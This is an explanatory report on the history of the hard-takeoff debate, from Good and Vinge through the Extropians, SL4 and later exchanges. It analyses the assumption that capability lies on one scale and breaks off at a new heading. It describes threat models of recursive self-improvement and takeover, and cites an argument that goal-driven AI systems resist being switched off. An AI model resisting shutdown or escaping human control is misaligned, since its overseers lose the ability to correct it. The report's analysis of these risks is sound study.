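# Hard takeoff of artificial intelligence: the arguments for and against, and the assumption that capability lies on one scale

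## What a hard takeoff is and where the idea came from

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff lasts hours, days or months, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Other names for a hard takeoff are "fast takeoff" and "foom", which imitates the sound of something igniting.

The length of a takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and engineers can need weeks to find out why a complicated program malfunctions. In a soft takeoff, people could watch early systems go wrong and correct later ones, but in a hard takeoff they would probably not have time to change the goals and safeguards they had built in at the start.

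The usual argument for a hard takeoff is based on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good enough at AI research can improve AI systems, and the improved systems can do the next round of improvement. If this makes AI capability grow faster and faster, the result is an intelligence explosion. Whether the process would take days, take decades, or stall depends on several premises. One of them, usually unstated, is that capability is a single quantity that a system can have more or less of.

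### Fast, discontinuous and local

The takeoff entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. Any of these three claims could be true without the others. A fast takeoff happens in a short time. An abrupt one contains a jump well above the earlier trend. In a local one, a single system or project gets far ahead of all others.

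Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every day. It grows about a thousandfold in ten days and about a billionfold in thirty. This growth is fast but smooth, and anyone who had measured the first five days could have predicted the thirtieth. The smoothness is less reassuring than it sounds, because the whole increase still happens within a month.

In the opposite case, capability grows by 10% a year for decades, triples overnight when somebody finds a new method, and then goes back to growing by 10% a year. The overnight jump equals more than eleven years of progress at the old rate, so it is a discontinuity, but the remaining growth could still take decades. The takeoff in either example may or may not be local. Capability could double daily in one laboratory while the others made no progress, or in all of them together because they read the same papers and bought the same chips.

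The best-known time bands come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures the time from human-level AI to "strong superintelligence", meaning far more intellectual capacity than all of present humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. He chose the bands for what people could do in each. In a fast takeoff they would have almost no time to deliberate, in a moderate one they would have some time to improvise responses, and in a slow one political institutions could adapt. A hard takeoff, as most people use the term, covers all of Bostrom's fast band and the quick end of his moderate one.

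"Slow takeoff" also has a second meaning, which has caused a good deal of confusion because two people can expect the same events and label them differently. Some later writers classify takeoffs by how the world economy grows rather than by how long they take. They call a takeoff slow, or gradual, if output accelerates along a fairly smooth curve, even if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and they call it hard only if there is a break in the curve.

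### Good's argument and Vinge's

The idea that machines might quickly surpass their makers is about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing based this on ways such machines might learn and improve their own abilities. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the argument's central step, in which machines design better machines. He had a version of the argument by 1959 and published the famous one in 1965.

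The passage that everyone quotes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is only a few sentences long and has three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer should therefore be able to improve on it.
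3. The improved machines can do the same again. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century. He guessed that it would consist largely of "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess at the design of its successors, because machines would design them.

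That forecast got the date wrong, but Good's reasoning did not depend on the date. More important for this report, he did not estimate how long each round of redesign would take or how much better each new machine would be. Without those two numbers, an "explosion" could take a weekend or a century. Also, his definition covers every intellectual activity, while the second step of his argument uses only one, machine design.

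Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He made the prediction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium (Vinge, 1993). To avoid the charge that such forecasts are always thirty years away, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because he thought that existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

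Vinge credited Good with the essence of the runaway, and added a reason to think that the rounds of improvement would get shorter. Natural selection tests solutions in the world, over generations. People can test them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including the creation of more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind appeared, and said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. Such an analogy can convey how large the change might be, but gives no reason to expect it to take a day rather than a decade.

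In the same paper, Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, a distinction that many later writers dropped. A weakly superhuman mind would be like a human one but run much faster. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say what. As an example, he imagined a dog's mind running at enormous speed but otherwise unchanged, and asked whether the equivalent of a thousand years would ever lead it to an idea that a person might have. He evidently doubted it, but remarked that rewiring the dog's mind first might make a difference. So already in 1993, "smarter than human" could mean either thinking faster or being capable of a different kind of thought.

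Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If people never managed to automate the growing complexity of design work, he wrote, hardware would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start. Seventeen years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, and he still expected it between 2005 and 2030.

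### Vinge's three outcomes

The distinction between hard and soft takeoffs appears in an email that Vinge wrote in September 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, had grown impatient with conversations about the Singularity that ranged widely without examining anything closely. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks from 6 September, anyone could join the argument on an email list called Extropians.

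In his message of 16 September, Vinge offered what he called a high-level taxonomy for planning purposes. It had three outcomes: the Singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognise it), there is a hard takeoff, or there is a soft takeoff. He gave no durations for either kind of takeoff, and said that each outcome could come about through many mechanisms. He saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff from AI. He thought that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop and then become explosive. He expected a very gentle takeoff from "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines growing together into one large organism.

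Vinge then ranked the scenarios by how likely he thought they were, though he called the exercise foolish. His first choice was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that arises among huge numbers of small networked processors. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never get the complexity of software under control. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. His first choice differs from the scenario that "hard takeoff" later brought to mind, in which one AI in one laboratory outpaces the rest of the world.

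Hanson objected the same day that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come once there were superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were neither part of the concept nor something Vinge was willing to defend. His complaint about speed was fair. Vinge had reduced his view to two propositions: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. Someone could accept both and still expect a soft takeoff. The case for speed needed its own argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer in the discussion, was already making one. He argued that a modest "seed AI" able to understand and rewrite its own design could reach superhuman ability very quickly.

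### The Extropians and SL4 lists

In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes the Extropians as an online group of techno-optimist libertarians and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind). Besides Hanson and Yudkowsky, he lists among the prominent members Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and three people often suggested as the inventor of Bitcoin: Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo.

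Perry Metzger founded the email list and soon handed it over to others, according to More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*. Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, later dated its start to "1991 or 1992". The list was private for its first years. A public archive opened only in the summer of 1996, and More told a subscriber that August that none existed for the previous five years. The surviving public archive runs from 1996 to 2003, when a successor list, extropy-chat, took over. The archive therefore lacks the list's early years, and people may well have made some of the arguments about a hard takeoff in private before it begins.

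Extropians discussed everything from life extension to the ethics of anarcho-capitalism, and some of them wanted a narrower forum. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, relayed three long-standing complaints about their mailing list: it had too little about what to do now, nobody on it had the resources to act, and too many of the posts were poor. He proposed a restricted list for people working to bring the Singularity about. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, which circulated among them, uses "hard take off" as an established term. It puts the earliest predictions between 2005 and 2010, and rules out an immediate hard takeoff because nanotechnology was not ready. In the FAQ, the term covers a transformation of the physical world as well as a rise in machine intelligence.

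SL4 followed in 2000, with its first email on 6 February, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top grade on Yudkowsky's scale of how much ideas about future technology shock people who meet them unprepared, and the list was for ideas at that level. It was smaller and stricter than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, with moderators who preferred advanced subjects to repeating the basics. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, names AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of a human mind) as the big topic, and whether it would be safe by default as one of the main disputes. The participant remembers Finney, More, Drexler, Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel among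 the big names from those years, but is no longer sure who was on which list.

He recalls SL4 dying down after a couple of years. That is probably too early, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists posts there by Dai from 2002 until 2008. By then the argument was moving to blogs. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky debated takeoff there at length in November and December 2008. Much of the dispute was about whether takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in February 2009. In 2011 a member proposed closing SL4 because hardly anyone wrote to it any more.

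### The one-dimensional capability model

Since Good, people who argue about takeoff have tended to speak of intelligence as an amount, which machines gain until they overtake people and then leave them far behind. During the 1998 discussion, Vinge compared the coming change to the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human, as though all three could be ranked on one scale. This view, made explicit, is the one-dimensional capability model, in which a single number both ranks all minds and determines how fast they can improve AI. The model combines three assumptions, and a person can hold one without the others.

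One assumption is that all minds can be ranked by capability in a single order. For any two minds, such as a chess program and a three-year-old child, either one is more capable or they are equal. If one mind is more capable than a second, and the second is more capable than a third, then the first is more capable than the third. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires less. His machine beats every person at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them however the activities are weighted. A single ranking must also compare minds that are each better at something.

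The model also requires units of intelligence, which a ranking alone does not supply. Geologists rank minerals by which will scratch which, on a scale from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. The order is sound, but the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 is far greater than between 8 and 9, so the numbers cannot be used for arithmetic. Suppose four AI systems, built in successive years, score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady progress. Replacing each score with 2 raised to the power of that score keeps the systems in the same order but gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, which looks like exponential growth. Saying that intelligence is "accelerating", or that one system is twice as intelligent as another, therefore requires a reason to prefer one set of scores to the other.

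The third assumption is that a system's position on the scale determines how fast it can improve AI. Even a good scale with proper units may lack this property. Height in centimetres ranks everyone in undisputed units, but a child and an adult who are both 150 centimetres tall will not grow at the same rate. For AI, the assumption means that two systems at the same level would advance the field equally quickly, whatever each was good at, with computing power and everything else they need either held fixed or rising in step with their intelligence. In mathematical terms, the rate at which capability changes is a function of capability alone. Someone who accepts all three assumptions can draw a takeoff as one line on a graph of intelligence against time, and whether the takeoff is hard or soft then depends on how steeply the line rises after it passes the human level.

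## The argument as it was made on the mailing lists

Yudkowsky developed his case for a hard takeoff in response to Max More. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, More questioned Vinge's assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually. He noticed that most people who heard Vinge's idea resisted the idea of human-level AI but accepted the leap beyond it fairly easily.

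Max More argued against a quick leap by pointing out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not yet used theirs to produce anything smarter. A machine might think faster than any one scientist, but a research community gets a similar advantage by dividing up the work. Even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for results. It would need better ideas about intelligence to get further, and More thought big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

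Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His doubt about sudden change in the world was more economic. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slow. Unless nanotechnology and robotics were already well advanced, anything physical would take time. Businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits began to show in their productivity.

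A person can hold either doubt without the other. An AI might become vastly superhuman over a weekend and then have to wait ten years for factories to be built. That would still be a hard takeoff, because its capability would have risen fast even though the world had not yet changed much.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky answered More on 7 September in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a post made up of extracts from his longer web page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998). He called More's doubt about the leap from human-level to superhuman AI the best objection anyone had raised. He said that trying to answer it had led him to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design document for a seed AI.

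Yudkowsky's answer used three quantities. Power is the raw computing available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's code produces from a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result, which he described in a later message as the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies that quickly produce more computing power.

In the short run, an AI's computing power is fixed, and even an AI that had spread across the whole Internet would have a maximum. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, but a more intelligent program can also optimise its own code better, which makes it more efficient. The AI could therefore become more intelligent repeatedly without any new hardware.

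Later that month Hanson turned the scheme into equations, and Yudkowsky accepted them with one quibble about terminology. P stands for power, O for optimisation (by then Yudkowsky's word for efficiency) and I for intelligence. An AI that put all its effort into improving one of the three would make it grow at a rate that depends on the present values of all of them:

- rate of growth of P = A(P, O, I)
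- rate of growth of O = B(P, O, I)
- rate of growth of I = C(P, O, I)

When A, B and C are all zero, the AI cannot design better chips, tighten its code or give itself new abilities, and it stops improving. Yudkowsky expected A to stay at zero until late in the process because he did not think an early AI could handle hardware research. Until then, hardware would improve only as fast as human engineers improved it, so the early rise had to come from B and C.

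This scheme is more detailed than the one-dimensional model because it separates hardware and code quality from intelligence. But it still treats intelligence as a single number, I, which determines both how well the AI rewrites its own program and when it becomes able to invent nanotechnology.

### The Transcend Point

Yudkowsky called the point where the loop becomes self-sustaining the Transcend Point. Beyond it, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". Before that point, the gains shrink until the AI gets stuck, or "bottlenecks".

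He gave no numbers, but a geometric series shows how much depends on which side of the point an AI is on. Suppose an AI's first change to its own code raises its intelligence by 10 points, and each gain makes possible another half as large. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total always stays below 20. If each gain is k times the one before and k is less than 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − k). With k = 0.9 the limit is 100 points, and with k = 0.99 it is 1,000. If k is 1, every gain is 10 points and the total has no limit, and if k is more than 1, each gain is also larger than the one before.

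A small change in k can therefore greatly change where the process ends. An AI that had made no progress for years might need only a slight improvement before its capability began to grow without limit, and people watching it might get little warning.

The series doesn't specify how long each round takes, though. If k is exactly 1 and each round takes a year, the AI gains 10 points a year forever, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. The value of k can also change. An AI could improve for thirty rounds with k above 1 and then run out of ideas or computing power.

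The problem of units comes up here too. In the example with k = 0.5, an AI that starts at 0 passes through levels 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 on its way to 20. If we instead score each version as 20 divided by its distance from 20, the same five versions score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The AI is bottlenecking on the old scores but doubling every round without limit on the new ones, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to prefer either set.

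### Architecture and the human level

Yudkowsky thought that an early seed AI could optimise parts of its program without understanding how they fitted together, but that it would soon run out of things to optimise. It would break through when it understood program architecture, because it could then design new abilities for itself or write a better AI outright. He thought this was probably the Transcend Point. He also thought it was the last bottleneck, but called that claim "just a guess".

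Yudkowsky expected the breakthrough to come before the AI reached the human level, and to carry it quickly past. One reason was what he called the AI Advantage, the ability to use fast, exact algorithms as part of thinking. He pictured a merger of Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him at chess the year before. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and look through a million moves in a fraction of a second. For programming, he imagined a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as directly as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. He reasoned that an AI with every human ability and these extras would already be well beyond human.

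More's best evidence was that humans seem to be stuck. Yudkowsky granted that all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that every mind might get stuck at that level, but he replied that people do not rewrite their own brains. Genes build a learning process, which wires the brain without any help from the resulting intelligence. So the fact that human brains have not taken off is weak evidence about a mind that can edit itself.

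That is a fair reply about brains, but it answers More's point about cognitive scientists less well. They have found it hard to learn how intelligence works through ordinary research. A seed AI would have the advantage of reading its own code, but it would still have to work out what a better design looks like.

Yudkowsky also saw that the amount of hardware could decide the outcome. Suppose the first crude seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it becomes as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to match its earlier intelligence, and the other 99% is free. This would be an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a new method can exploit at once. If human programmers instead wrote very efficient code from the start, the AI might reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power and have no hardware to spare. It could stay at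 the human level for years while hardware doubled two or three times, though Yudkowsky thought ten years was the upper limit. Measured from the human level, a takeoff with such a pause would be soft, even if its last stage were sudden.

### Snaps and bottlenecks

On 8 September Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI's history would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that a gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to keep improving itself or does not, so the AI is always either improving rapidly or stuck. It would improve slowly only when people worked on the program or gave it more hardware.

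Hanson accepted that this could happen but asked why we should expect it. In *AI big wins* (Hanson, 1998) he pointed out that the world had long had positive feedback, and that people had long been redesigning AI architectures, without any break in the trend. He then considered the shape of the function C. If C is concave, so that each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of improvement than the last, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, so that each extra unit adds more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. Many functions are neither, and Hanson asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic.

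Yudkowsky replied on 25 September that the same optimisation trick does not work twice. He compared reusing it to an old joke about compressing all of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to one byte by compressing it over and over. He argued that small gains therefore die out, but a large gain frees enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself, which is likely to bring another large gain.

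He also argued that, because computers and brains work at such different speeds, it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if a jump happened at just the pace that people would see as slow and steady. Two days later Yudkowsky wrote, more concretely, that each version of the AI would either achieve everything it could within a few hours or bog down in a run that would take centuries, and the programmers would then tinker with it and try again.

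A slow, visible climb in AI capability would be less of a coincidence than it sounds. If the climb could take anywhere from an hour to a thousand years, with every tenfold band equally likely, there would be about seven bands. Two of them cover the range from one year to a hundred years, so the chance of a slow, visible climb would be nearly 30%. Yudkowsky conceded that programmers might only be able to work on things that happened at that pace.

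His most general claim was that, for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) produces a curve that is "either flat or sharp". Here y is the AI's level and y′ is the rate at which it rises. This is mathematically wrong. If f is constant, the curve is a straight line, and if f(y) is the square root of y, then y grows roughly as the square of time, which is neither flat nor sharp.

This exchange produced the clearest statement of the single-scale assumption. Hanson had objected that an AI would use up its easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky welcomed the objection and replied that societies advance steadily because they contain all sorts of minds, from plodders to the occasional genius who breaks a deadlock. An AI, he wrote, "is a single person, and its level of intelligence is unitary". He added that this wasn't necessarily true, only truer of an AI than of a society. He asked readers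 to imagine that all physicists had the same brainpower. None of them would arrive at Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were as intelligent as Newton, and they would then stay at that level until they all became as intelligent as Einstein.

Yudkowsky compared such a mind to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. If the climber can't reach the next rung in the first few tries, more practice on the same rung will hardly help, and it stays there until a human gives it a boost.

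The argument for sudden jumps in capability works only if one kind of ability is enough for every improvement the AI makes to itself. Suppose it needs neater code for one improvement, a new mathematical idea for the next and a month of experiments for the one after that. Whatever it was worst at would then limit it at each stage, and its progress could look much like the uneven but continuous progress of a society. So the prediction of sudden jumps depends more heavily on the assumption that capability lies on one scale than the prediction that AI will eventually surpass people does.

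### A few big insights or many small ones

The dispute about curves rested on a disagreement about what AI progress consists of. Yudkowsky saw the history of the field as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". If intelligence comes from a handful of deep ideas, a program that finds the next one could leap ahead.

Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that if most progress came from half a dozen insights, somebody should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He argued that this is plainly not so, and that most of the skill must therefore lie in many small insights that people pick up over years of reading and practice.

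Yudkowsky answered the challenge the same day with one line on each of five systems and ideas. He described the insight behind neural networks as capturing a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He also summed up general relativity in two sentences, but admitted that understanding them takes years. That admission helps Hanson, because if a two-sentence insight is of little use without years of study, an AI would also need those years or some quick substitute for them.

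Both men cited the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Around 1980 Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that made discoveries by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could improve those heuristics by applying them to one another. It was one of the closest things anyone had to a self-improving AI. Like his earlier program AM, it improved for a while and then levelled off. Lenat went on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one small piece at a time.

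According to Hanson, Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting a great many small chunks of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong." He wrote that Cyc had failed all its major goals, so Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed with many small ones. They still disagreed in 2008, when Hanson contributed a post titled "I Heart Cyc" to their debate.

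Cyc and EURISKO cannot settle the dispute. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc stored its knowledge in the wrong form, as a "semantic net" of linked concepts. If he was right, its failure is not evidence about how many pieces of knowledge a mind needs. EURISKO stopped improving, which fits Yudkowsky's account of bottlenecks, since he had said that it could not program new domains for itself. Its stall fits Hanson's expectation of diminishing returns equally well.

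John Clark, another member of the list, wondered whether the dispute mattered. He asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise so much. Clark still had a point, because a hard takeoff does not require big insights if enough small ones arrive quickly.

One participant in the same thread raised a different obstacle. Many hard problems involve searching through possibilities whose number grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so ten times the computing power might bring only a modest improvement in problem-solving. Yudkowsky suggested that quantum computers should be able to handle such searches, at least in theory. They help much less than that when a search has no structure to exploit, because even the best possible quantum method needs roughly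 the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices then takes about 2 to the power of 50 steps instead of 2 to the power of 100, and every two further choices still double the work.

### Whether the past counts as evidence

Hanson mainly objected to Yudkowsky's method. On 8 September he asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions were based on, if past growth in intelligence was not a guide to seed AI. People had been making themselves more capable for a hundred thousand years. He thought this growth had spread across whole societies rather than being concentrated in any one creature, and had come mostly from many small improvements.

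Yudkowsky answered that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. He described evolution improving humans as "B" optimising "A", and a seed AI as "C" optimising "C", which he expected to behave quite differently. Hanson offered culture as a counterexample. He argued that cultures are fully self-enhancing, because people can choose to change what they teach their children, yet cultures have not improved explosively.

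Yudkowsky distrusted analogies but used many, citing the history of AI, the printing press and the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. Hanson noticed this and read the same history differently. He argued that the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Past breakthroughs had raised the rate at which humanity could grow, but reaching the higher level still took a long time. Hanson thought this record might lead someone to expect faster growth in future, but that it fell far short of supporting "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had built up culture and population, but their intelligence had not gone on to raise itself, as an AI's would.

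Yudkowsky maintained that he was simulating an abstract system, not drawing an analogy, but said he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following his equation. He said he had projected the result from his model of the seed AI he had designed. In a later message he held that people could argue usefully about the dynamics of a specific AI, and that anything else was "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve.

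On 17 September, according to Yudkowsky's reply, Hanson listed processes that might serve as a guide, including the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, the growth of cities, scientific progress and the record of actual learning programs. Yudkowsky rejected them all, writing "None, of course." This made his position hard to attack or support, because nobody had built the seed AI whose behaviour he was describing. Hanson asked what could count as empirical support for a theory if no past case was relevant, but he did not get much of an answer.

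He did get a clear hypothesis, which was that an intelligence a few times greater than a human's would very quickly develop nanotechnology and reach billions of times human intelligence. The next day Yudkowsky told the list that he thought he could have a superhuman AI running within five years, given the computing power of a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

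He also used nanotechnology to answer More's doubt about rapid change in the world, since machines that build things atom by atom would not have to wait for human factories. But he said that he could not visualise nanotechnology himself and was taking Eric Drexler's word for what it could do.

By the end of September, Yudkowsky and Hanson were repeating themselves. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose intelligence had jumped could think of new ways to improve itself, so running out of its old ideas need not stop it. Hanson replied that they seemed to be "going in circles". He argued that science and industry also keep finding new ideas, yet their growth has rarely been faster than exponential.

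### From the Extropians to SL4

By 2002 the picture of a hard takeoff had become familiar and rather lurid. A member of the Extropians list called spike66 described the "hardest" version he knew, in which an AI writes all the software it needs in the last few minutes, then uploads every sentient being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. He asked the fans of hard takeoff whether he had got it right. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do that.

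On SL4, people argued more about how self-modification would work. In February 2002 Ben Goertzel distinguished three kinds, in a passage that Christian Szegedy and Yudkowsky both quoted in their replies. A human brain can change its higher-level ways of learning, but its basic learning algorithms stay fixed. An enhanced brain might also gain new neurotransmitters or neurons that conduct signals differently. A third kind of brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level. Yudkowsky's phrase about "C" optimising "C" covers all three, but they need not lead to the same result. A system that can change only its higher-level ways of learning may improve for a while and then be limited by the basic algorithms it cannot change.

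That June, in a thread that began as "How hard a Singularity?", Goertzel argued that an AI would pick up many patterns of thought implicitly, by interacting with others in a shared environment. When asked what kind of algorithm could do this, he said that Novamente, the AI system he was developing, would use a general learning mechanism. If he was right, a young AI would do part of its learning at the pace of the people around it, however fast its processors were.

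The old dispute about insights returned in 2005 as one about how many people it takes to build an AI. Michael Wilson, who had tried to design one with others, thought the work did not divide well, and said he would not be surprised if the first general AI came from "one mad genius" with a team of helpers. Justin Corwin (2005), who reposted Wilson's remarks to SL4, strongly disagreed. He wrote that other people had designed the computer clusters, file system and parallel-processing software that determined what Google could do, even though the company looked like the simple idea of two graduate students. He added that single minds get stuck, make conceptual mistakes or lose interest. Corwin was writing about human designers, but a lone seed AI might have the same problems unless it could make up for them with varied copies of itself.

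### The dispute over code in 2010

When the subject came up again on extropy-chat in November 2010, Michael Anissimov argued for a hard takeoff by listing advantages that a general AI would have over a person. It would probably never sleep. It could give extra computing power to whichever part of its mind was most useful at the moment, absorb new hardware directly into its brain, and copy itself. It would also have a special sense for code. He wrote that lizards have brain modules for sizing up other lizards, but that humans did not evolve to process code, and that future superintelligences would marvel that humans could write any.

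Samantha Atkins (2010), in *Hard Takeoff*, went through the list point by point. She had written software for a living for thirty years and agreed that humans are bad at it, but she saw no reason why a general AI would have to be good at it. People think with networks of neurons yet have no special sense for neural networks, and an AI could likewise match or exceed human general intelligence without being an expert in its own code. An AI built to play chess would not necessarily understand programs. On the point about lizards, she replied that an AI does not evolve, so it would have a module for code only if somebody designed one.

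Atkins also argued that an AI modelled on the brain might store what it learned in such a tangled way that it could copy itself whole but not pass on one skill separately. It might also be so tightly integrated that no part could run faster alone. She questioned whether it would even want to improve itself. On this question Anissimov relied on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goal-driven system will seek resources and resist being switched off. Atkins answered that people can improve themselves in many ways but few take the trouble, and that an AI under its owners' control would work on whatever they chose. She mostly conceded the point about the use of outside computers.

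Atkins's objection about code challenges the central assumption of the one-dimensional model, because it separates general intelligence from skill at improving AI. But developers can get around the objection by deliberately building in that skill. Yudkowsky planned to do this in 1998 with his codic cortex, and Atkins herself wrote that if she were pursuing general AI, she would probably start with tools that help programmers.

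### The reunion of January 2026

Yudkowsky and More debated AI again on 9 January 2026, in an online meeting with Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, two other veterans of the Extropians list. The discussion was now more about danger than speed. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer sides with the transhumanists, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with the opaque methods of current language models would inevitably kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who had once promoted superintelligence, now wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More emphasised the risk of going without advanced AI, which might save people from dying of old age.

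*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk in which Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued that an early Singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. If human-level AI comes early, it strains the computers of its day, and few copies can run. If the software takes longer to develop, hardware gets cheaper, and the first people to develop it can run many fast copies. At the reunion, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that they might have originated the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world to make paperclips.

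### The argument as a list of premises

Yudkowsky listed his own assumptions in his message of 17 September 1998, and said that arguments for a Singularity usually relied on only some of them. One was that a program could outdo human intelligence on less hardware, even if only at designing computers or writing efficient code. An AI could satisfy this assumption by being better than people at one kind of work, without ranking above them in general.

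The full argument, including the steps that critics made explicit, has eight premises. The first seven lead to a hard takeoff in AI capability. The eighth is needed only for the further claim that the world changes within weeks.

1. People will build a seed AI that understands program architecture well enough to redesign itself. This requires one kind of skill and no single scale.
2. The human level is not a ceiling. This needs no single scale either, since it is enough that an AI can do better than people at each important task taken separately.
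3. A more intelligent AI is better at improving AI. **This uses a single scale**, because it treats skill at AI research as a result of general intelligence. Atkins's objection applies here.
4. Beyond the Transcend Point, each gain makes possible another that is at least as large. **This uses a single scale**, and one with units, because it compares the sizes of gains.
5. Nothing else stops the process before the AI is far above the human level, such as a shortage of computing power, slow experiments or a missing ability. **Yudkowsky's version uses a single scale**, because one level of intelligence stands for all the AI's abilities and none of them can lag behind.
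6. The rounds of improvement are short enough for the whole rise to take months at most. This is a claim about time and uses no scale of intelligence.
7. An AI that becomes far better at designing AI also becomes far better at science, engineering and other important work. **This uses a single scale**, because it assumes that the abilities rise together.
8. The AI can quickly turn its abilities into physical change, through nanotechnology or something equally fast. This uses no single scale and depends on physics, factories and the cooperation of other people.

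## When self-improvement accelerates and when it levels off

If capability is a single number, one equation can express three of these premises together: a more intelligent AI is better at improving AI, its gains do not shrink, and the rounds of improvement are short. The equation shows what follows from each version of the premises, but not whether they are true. Small differences between versions lead to very different results.

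### Recursive Moore's Law

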